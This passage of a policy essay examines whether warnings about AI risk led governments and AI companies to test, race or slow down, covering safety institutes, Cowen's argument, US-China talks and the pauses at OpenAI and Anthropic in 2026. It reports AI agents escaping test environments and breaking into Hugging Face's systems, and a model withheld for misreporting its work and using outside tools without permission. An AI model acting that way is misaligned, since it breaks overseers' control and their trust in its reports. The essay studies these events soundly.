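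The Future of Life Institute had called for a ban a year before the bill, in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement has about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. Of the measures discussed here, the bill comes closest to a proposal made in a warning. Its sponsors must at least have accepted that superintelligence is feasible, since nobody needs to ban a technology they consider impossible. But fear of losing control may not have been their only motive. Sanders has also campaigned against AI as a threat to jobs and a source of power for billionaires, and those concerns could lead someone to want the same ban.

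### What the institutes have done

In early 2025, TIME called the British AI Safety Institute's programme for evaluating AI's risks the most advanced of any government's. The institute had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart and had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. Its staff check whether a model could help somebody carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, how well it acts on its own, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. The institute also released Inspect, a free tool for running such tests, and provided the staff for an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired and 30 countries supported. This work fits the institute's mission, set out in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances in AI.

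The institute had to negotiate access to the labs' models. In June 2023 Sunak announced that the labs had promised "early or priority access", but nobody had agreed on what that meant. British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The labs refused, since anyone with the weights has the model, and officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. The testers use the models through a chat window instead. They worried that a company could watch the tests and teach its model to pass them, so the labs agreed to keep no logs. The testers don't type in classified information. To learn whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, they ask it about a harmless one that calls for the same skills.

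These tests can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluation isn't strong enough to do so. The test of Google's Gemini Ultra before its release found no significant new risks, but this is little evidence of the institute's value, because the model may have been harmless. Joint tests with the American institute were more informative. They found that a version of Claude was better than any other model either institute had tested at software tasks that could speed up AI research, and that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards.

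Such findings lower the risk only if someone acts on them, for example if a company fixes the flaw or holds back the model, or a government steps in. In January 2025 TIME judged that the institute had not yet shown that its testing made AI safer, partly because it often kept both its results and the companies' responses secret. Better evidence appeared that September, when OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) described two flaws that the American institute, by then under its new name, had found in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that the two institutes' attacks on its safeguards had led it to redesign part of them.

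Government testers have made some products harder to abuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic might not have found the same flaws as quickly on their own. It is much less certain that this lowered the risk of a catastrophe. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent threatened users' accounts, and stronger safeguards against misuse do little about a model that escapes its developer's control. The companies also chose which repairs to publicise. An institute that relies on voluntary access has reason to avoid quarrels with the labs, as Irving admitted. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but it had put none before Parliament when TIME wrote about the institute six months later.

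There is even less evidence about the laws, because California's has applied for less than a year and those of New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. The British institute now issues risk warnings itself. When it wrote to Burnham in November 2026, it had been testing AI models for three years, which made its warning harder for a prime minister to dismiss than an open letter.

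## When have governments answered warnings by competing or loosening rules?

Rishi Sunak responded to the extinction statement by having officials test AI models. The economist Tyler Cowen expected the US government to respond to such a warning by building AI faster.

### Cowen's argument

In April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, Cowen called the people who warn of doom "de facto the greatest accelerationists". He compared existential risk to Social Security, the state pension. American voters trust Democrats more on that issue, so mentioning it helps Democrats even when a Republican has a better point. The national security establishment, he wrote, "owns" existential risk in the same way, so talk of doomsday gives security officials more say over AI, whatever the speaker wants.

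That June, a few days after the extinction statement, Cowen set out the remaining steps in *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*. In his account, security officials see their job as defeating foreign adversaries, and they push aside the staff of ordinary regulatory agencies. They don't want a treaty on AI because they doubt that anyone could check whether China or Russia was complying. They also learn from the warnings that AI can be extremely powerful and conclude that American technology must always be superior, so the government speeds up the research.

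Cowen doesn't think AI poses an extinction risk, and he wants American dominance, so he would mostly welcome the outcome he predicted. His argument also depends on officials taking the claim about AI's power more seriously than the claim about losing control of it.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security officials take charge of AI | They take over from civil agencies and cite the warnings | Civil agencies stay in charge, or security officials were already involved |
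| They reject international limits | They refuse to negotiate because they can't verify compliance | They negotiate limits anyway |
| They speed up AI development | They spend money or cut rules because AI is so dangerous | The people speeding it up deny the danger or have other reasons |

American security officials were already competing with China over AI before ChatGPT. Congress created a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and its members urged heavy spending to stay ahead of China. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. So officials' interest in beating China does not by itself show that the warnings of 2023 had the effect Cowen predicted.

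### Einstein's letter

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. It warned that a uranium chain reaction might make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" possible, and that a single one, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Einstein asked the government to keep in contact with physicists and help speed up their experiments. When the economist Alexander Sachs brought him the letter in October, Roosevelt took its aim to be making sure "the Nazis don't blow us up", and he set up a committee within days.

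The committee began with $6,000 for materials and moved slowly. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort only in October 1941, after British scientists concluded that about 25 pounds of the right kind of uranium would make a bomb. Their report was also a warning, with much better evidence than Einstein's letter. The letter got the government involved, but the Manhattan Project might have started at about the same time without it.

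The episode supports Cowen in one respect, since Roosevelt immediately saw the warning as a matter of beating a foreign enemy. But Einstein asked for faster research, and he worried about what Germany would do with the bomb, not about a weapon that its own makers could not control. The letter therefore can't show that Cowen is right to claim that people who ask for caution will get the same response.

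Szilard's later experience is closer to Cowen's point, because he had drafted the original warning but no longer had any say over the programme. In July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, he was collecting scientists' signatures on a petition for restraint in using the bomb against Japan. He sent it through official channels, and it never reached President Truman.

American secrecy also helped prompt a warning in Moscow. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to build a bomb. Stalin's government restarted uranium research that autumn, though it also had intelligence from Britain. This is an early example of the problem Bostrom described, in which an adversary learns that an idea is valuable because someone is suppressing it.

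### "Situational Awareness"

In the same document, Leopold Aschenbrenner both warned of the danger of AI and called for efforts to win the AI race. He had already called AGI "the most powerful weapon man has ever created" in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. There he rejected both shutting AI down and simply going ahead, and proposed an "Operation Warp Speed" for alignment, named after the American crash programme for covid vaccines.

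In his long essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that superintelligence could come soon after. He thought researchers could probably learn to control such systems but might fail if progress became very fast. He also thought the labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them, and that the government would have to step in by 2027 or 2028 because no start-up could handle superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wanted security officials in charge, an outcome Cowen had predicted warnings would bring about by accident. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen argues that the United States would lose the race if it either nationalised AI or slowed it down.

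Ivanka Trump recommended Aschenbrenner's essay on social media in September 2024, six weeks before her father won the election, and Aschenbrenner raised a large investment fund based on its forecasts. In August 2026, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Risks to Human Survival and Frontier AI Research") (余, 2026) retold those forecasts on the Chinese site Sina Finance, including the mobilisation of power, chips and energy that opens a technological contest between nations. The column also warned that safety was lagging far behind. None of this shows that an official in the United States or China made a decision because of the essay.

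The best candidate for such a decision came five months after publication, in November 2024. The leading recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund AI and data centre companies through long-term contracts, and the defence secretary to give their supplies the highest priority. The recommendation contained nothing about losing control of AGI.

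The timing and subject are consistent with Aschenbrenner's influence, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project was already common. Altman had used it in his 2015 email to Musk, and the economist Samuel Hammond had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in 2023. The commission exists to examine the risks of America's relationship with China, so its members had reason to recommend competing with China even without a warning about superintelligence.

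US policymakers may have been wrong to think China was racing them to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that China has not obviously talked or acted, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of a race, and they trace much of the lobbying to the technology industry. They also point out that the US has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025, but its purpose was to use AI in scientific research.

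Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, is a better example of an official who believed a warning and drew Cowen's conclusion from it. Days before leaving office in January 2025, he told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. Three months earlier, his office had overseen a presidential memorandum on AI that responded to the danger with both competition and safety measures. It directed agencies to adopt AI faster and protect the American lead, but it also gave the AI Safety Institute a central role in testing new models.

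### The reversals of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to undo anything done under it that stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week. In June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

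In the United States, the change of government explains most of this shift. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Most of the order had little to do with warnings of extinction, so Trump would have had much the same reasons to revoke it if nobody had made those warnings.

Cowen's explanation also fits these officials badly because they did not share the fear that supposedly drove them. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. His wish for American dominance did not depend on believing that AI was about to become a superweapon.

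In his June column, Cowen also predicted that the extinction statement would produce a "backlash", which fits 2025 better than his first prediction. Many of the signatories were building AI, so people would ask why they didn't stop. The signatories also came mostly from the West Coast, with few from the Midwest or South, and they offered no policies. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote one of the loudest replies that month. According to Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'*, he dismissed the fears of killer AI and argued that the real risk was failing to pursue AI with "maximum force and speed" while China did. CNBC noted that he was investing in AI start-ups.

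Andreessen backed Trump in 2024 and later said that meetings with Biden's officials about AI had helped him decide. Warnings may thus have encouraged rules that alienated some rich investors, and those investors then helped to elect Trump, who removed the rules. Each step is plausible, but the explanation as a whole is weak because the investors had other complaints about Biden, such as his policies on cryptocurrency and taxes, and Trump might well have won without their support.

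Vance later reasoned in the way Cowen had expected. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a race with China ends with AI taking over. But he said he didn't know whether a pause was possible, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. The scenario was published in April, after the speech in Paris, so it can't have influenced that speech.

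#### Britain and France

A change of government explains less in Europe. Labour took office in Britain promising binding rules for the most powerful models, and renamed the institute seven months later. The French government chose the title "AI Action Summit" before Trump's election and used the event to attract investment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, mainly to help European companies compete. These governments wanted growth and feared falling further behind the United States and China. Britain also had an obvious reason to please the new administration in Washington.

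The renamed institutes kept much of their work. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that his institute would concentrate on serious dangers with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The American centre was to test for similar dangers and look for threats in foreign models. Cowen was partly right, since both governments kept studying the dangers that belonged to national security. But the security label also preserved some of the mitigation. Officials went on testing models, and the American centre found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that September.

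### Talks with China

By 2026 the Trump administration was taking steps that its early statements on AI had not suggested. Trump signed an order setting up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early government access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. His officials also reportedly discussed taking stakes in the largest AI companies. Early in the year the Pentagon came close to using what *AI 157 Burn the Boats* called "extreme options" in a dispute with Anthropic. Security officials had clearly become more involved, but intelligence staff were by then using Claude to interpret data and plan operations, so they could see why it mattered without a forecast of extinction.

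In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) explains that the talks are called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because both sides agreed to use Trump's preferred term for all AI. The name therefore doesn't show that they were discussing machines far more capable than people. The two governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

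The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". One was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's own record of the Shenzhen meeting adds little, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

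The talks count against Cowen's claim that American officials would see no point in an agreement, but it is less clear that warnings led to them. Reuters reported the plan on 21 July, before the heads of the American labs called for a slowdown in September. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. In July, escaped OpenAI agents also broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. An incident like that gives governments a practical reason to want a telephone line, whatever they think of the risk of extinction.

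### What Beijing made of the danger

Chinese regulators had planned for losing control of AI well before 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a safety framework of September 2024, which did not rule out that future AI could copy itself, gather resources and compete with humans for control. A year later, the regulators added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 they issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

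In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an even more direct warning. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs.

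That warning is only one sentence in a long essay mostly about cooperation, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the failures of existing institutions. The author does not call for slower development and wants to leave industry room to experiment. The essay also criticises unnamed countries for export controls and for stretching the idea of national security, a clear reference to the United States. It recommends starting with uncontroversial projects such as disaster relief and disease monitoring, which would do little to protect against a superintelligence. A Chinese official could fully believe the extinction warning and also find it useful as an argument against American chip controls.

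Other officials in Beijing saw the danger as a foreign one. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times also reported that Global Times, a state newspaper, had attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. This is close to what Cowen expected of American officials. A security ministry treats a warning about powerful AI as information about a rival's capabilities, and sees a request for restraint as a trick. But Chen called for stronger AI security, and China did not abandon its rules on loss of control as a result.

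### How Cowen's prediction has fared

Cowen's forecast did poorly at first. The commerce department housed the American institute, Britain's technology ministry ran its own, and both governments began by testing models. Sullivan's memorandum fits the forecast better, though it also expanded testing. The loosening of 2025 looks like what Cowen predicted, but the people responsible mostly denied the danger or loosened rules for economic reasons, and a new president would probably have revoked the order anyway.

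His argument is most convincing as an account of how governments resist later warnings. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration can call any slowdown strategically dangerous because it treats American primacy in technology as a matter of national security. Vance's answer to Douthat followed the same reasoning. Whether or not warnings started the race, this reasoning requires only a rival to cite when someone asks for a pause.

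According to Cowen, security officials distrusted limits on AI systems because nobody could check them. The agreements of 2026 have not yet tested this explanation, since neither a telephone line nor a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions slows either country down or requires inspectors. A joint limit on training the most powerful models would show whether Cowen was right, because Washington would have to decide what proof of China's compliance to accept.

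## Have AI companies slowed down because of warnings?

AI companies can slow down without an inspection agreement between the US and China, and people have been asking them to since 2023. In 2026, some companies held back models or delayed training. Showing that a warning caused one of these delays requires knowing whether the company would otherwise have moved faster, and whether it was responding to a forecast or to something its own models had just done.

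### The six months after the pause letter

No leading lab is known to have stopped training models more powerful than GPT-4 in response to the pause letter of March 2023. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. OpenAI may have done roughly what the signers wanted for a while, since Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. But he didn't present this as a response to the letter, which he criticised for lacking technical detail.

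Elon Musk signed the letter, but he had incorporated a new AI lab, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the letter's date. He therefore can't have founded it in response to the pause failing, though he may have expected it to fail. When he publicly launched xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. Altman had reasoned the same way in his 2015 email to Musk.

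Musk may have both feared AI and wanted time for his own company, xAI, to catch up. He was preparing to launch it as a competitor when he asked everyone to slow down, and the proposed limit would have held back the leaders while leaving xAI free to close the gap. Its first model, Grok-1, came out that November and was weaker than GPT-4.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who ran OpenAI's research, signed the extinction statement in 2023. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so that product deadlines wouldn't push them to cut corners. They also planned to advance their AI's abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. By April 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion.

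The plan removes one source of pressure, since a company without customers doesn't have to rush out a chatbot because a rival has one. But it still gives rivals another well-funded lab to worry about. The plan could also change. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do. Gradual release would bring back some of the commercial pressure the founders had wanted to avoid.

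### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic made the clearest early commitment to slow down. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic based this promise on a forecast, because no model at the time came close to posing the dangers the policy described.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. According to TIME, the new policy still called for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

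This change fits the race models, in which the leading company can be more careful the further ahead it is. But it also weakens the original promise a good deal. Outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic had the promised safety measures, but only Anthropic's leaders decide whether they consider themselves ahead.

### Delays after tests and escapes

OpenAI announced the first large delays of 2026 in response to its models' behaviour, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. Li (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* that the company kept testing Astra but paused any internal work with it that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

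Eleven days later, OpenAI went further by pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident and the early test evidence on Astra as its reasons.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the release and had released the model by 11 September, at most five weeks after the first pause.

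OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it had cancelled the release. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks unaided. But it was less honest than the previous version about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

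Abandoning a finished model is expensive, and OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that test results can stop a release. It's weaker evidence of a slowdown. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two more GPT-6 models in September alone, a pace that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called "breakneck". It said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A company might also have withheld GPT-6.1 without worrying about catastrophe, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work.

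Still, forecasts played some part in these delays. OpenAI first set out its Preparedness Framework, which contains the "Critical" threshold, in 2023, when nobody had a model like Astra. Its staff had to imagine the danger to write a test for it and decide in advance what OpenAI would have to do after a bad result. Without the framework, OpenAI would probably have noticed that Astra was good at hacking, but it would have had more freedom to decide what to do about it. The Hugging Face hack, on the other hand, would have happened whatever anyone had forecast, and OpenAI could hardly have carried on as before.

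| Announced in 2026 | What the company held back | What prompted the delay, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Tests of the model's hacking abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI: some frontier training and evaluation | The Hugging Face incident and early tests of Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of honesty and of staying within the assigned task |
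| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A decision to require better security and alignment, with no incident behind it |
| 30 November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model for capabilities research, for 14 days | Concern about AI that improves AI too quickly |

### The calls for a slower pace

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. They were asking for the means to slow down later and did not commit their employers to anything.

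In September, lab heads Altman and Amodei also called for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Hassabis and Musk backed the call, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported. At an OpenAI staff meeting, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked this shift to resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and disclosures about agents escaping from their test environments.

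There were so many causes at once that no one can say how much the warnings contributed. Researchers had warned about loss of control for two decades without getting such a response from the heads of all these companies, which suggests that the escapes mattered a great deal. But the escapes probably alarmed people more because researchers had already warned them what such incidents might lead to. OpenAI also had a practical reason to consider slowing down, because it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

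A lab's call for a joint pause doesn't show that it wants one, because a lab that expects no agreement but wants to look responsible will make the same call. Amodei's September plan had three parts: evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and has since begun working with some. Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but their presence doesn't slow it down.

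### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay in November is the best candidate for a slowdown prompted by a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay was proactive and was not caused by any safety or security incident.

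Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build the next. At the extreme, models would build their successors without any human understanding the process. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

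Amodei's account is the only public evidence for why Anthropic delayed. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and faced open criticism over its safety record, so it had other reasons to look careful. His explanation is still plausible, because he had been making the same forecast for months and the delay put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

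Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that people can build it safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He therefore accepts much of the usual argument for racing while trying to go more slowly. Altman and Brockman took a similar position the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people but called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

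### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though a delay of that length can matter a lot to one company. Lifland (2026) gave the figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* the day after Amodei's essay appeared.

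The estimate comes from a computer model of AI research. In the model, human researchers, AI assistants and computing power together produce better methods, which produce better AI, which speeds up the research. The forecasters run the model with and without the delay and compare when dangerous capabilities arrive. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, they use a range of values and report the median result.

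The delay shrinks so much because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep improving methods and running smaller experiments with existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn. They mainly lose the help the new model would have given them during those six weeks. If that model would have made their research 6 percent faster, to use an invented number, then getting it 42 days late means they lose about two and a half days of progress.

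Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which should slow its progress further. If the next model turned out to be the dangerous one, the delay would be longer than the median, closer to the full six weeks. The figure also measures only time, so if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it may lower the risk by more than a delay of two or three days would suggest.

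A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new AI model. The table gives Lifland's median estimates and results from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
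|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

These figures assume that the wait stays in force the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Even then the gain is modest, because researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

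These estimates come from forecasters who expect very fast progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, forecasts that AI able to fully automate AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down. But people who doubt that AI speeds up research much have no reason to expect a longer delay from a waiting period, because withholding an assistant that doesn't help much would slow research only a little.

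### Is Anthropic a safe company?

On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the commitments it had dropped in February. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

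Amodei gives the company's best answer to this charge in his essay, published 12 days after the statement. He argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer through a "Race to the Top", in which its good practices attract staff and customers, and rivals copy the practices to keep up. For example, he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. He concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field.

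The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) responds to this concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that if Anthropic races to superintelligence to lead the race to the top, it draws its rivals into both races. By Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second place. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If they are, getting everyone else to match them would not justify the extra speed.

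The signers are right that Anthropic builds the kind of system it warns about, and Amodei doesn't deny it. Whether this makes the company unsafe depends on how much it improves its rivals' behaviour and how much it speeds them up. Amodei's recruitment story is some evidence that it improves their behaviour, but he has a strong interest in believing that. The training delay partly answers the complaint about February, since Anthropic did hold back voluntarily. But rivals and regulators can't plan around a pause that a company is free to shorten or skip next time.

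The AI Futures Project objects that Amodei's measures are far too small. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Lifland calls the November essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

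### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics who want faster development suspect Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. The plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each lab, and would let the government block dangerous training. Richer labs can more easily afford these measures, and slowing frontier development benefits the companies already leading it.

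Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025 about California's SB 53. Amodei replied that the bill's heaviest duties fell on Anthropic and its largest competitors, since companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue were exempt, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. In the November plan, he also opposes two protections that a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want: a federal law that would broadly stop states from passing stricter ones, and an exemption from liability for harm merely because a company complied with the rules.

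The exemption for start-ups below the threshold makes the charge less convincing but doesn't refute it, because a new lab that grew large enough to threaten Anthropic would lose the exemption just as it was catching up. A rule can also both serve a company's interests and lower the risk, as the disclosure laws that Anthropic supported may do. Even if Sacks proved his accusation about Amodei's motives, that wouldn't show whether the waiting period or the inspections would work.

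### Shared limits

OpenAI said its summer pause hurt it competitively and argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic gave much the same reason in February, when it dropped its promises. Both companies are now looking for limits that several labs could adopt together.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Each lab would commit not to go below an agreed loss until researchers had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. To allow comparison, he published how OpenAI's loss had fallen since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Labs rarely share such figures,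 and the exchange let rivals see how fast each company was moving.

Some of the best public evidence shows progress at OpenAI and Anthropic speeding up despite the warnings. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a "remarkable acceleration" in OpenAI's progress over the previous year or so. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Progress might have been faster still without any delays the warnings caused.

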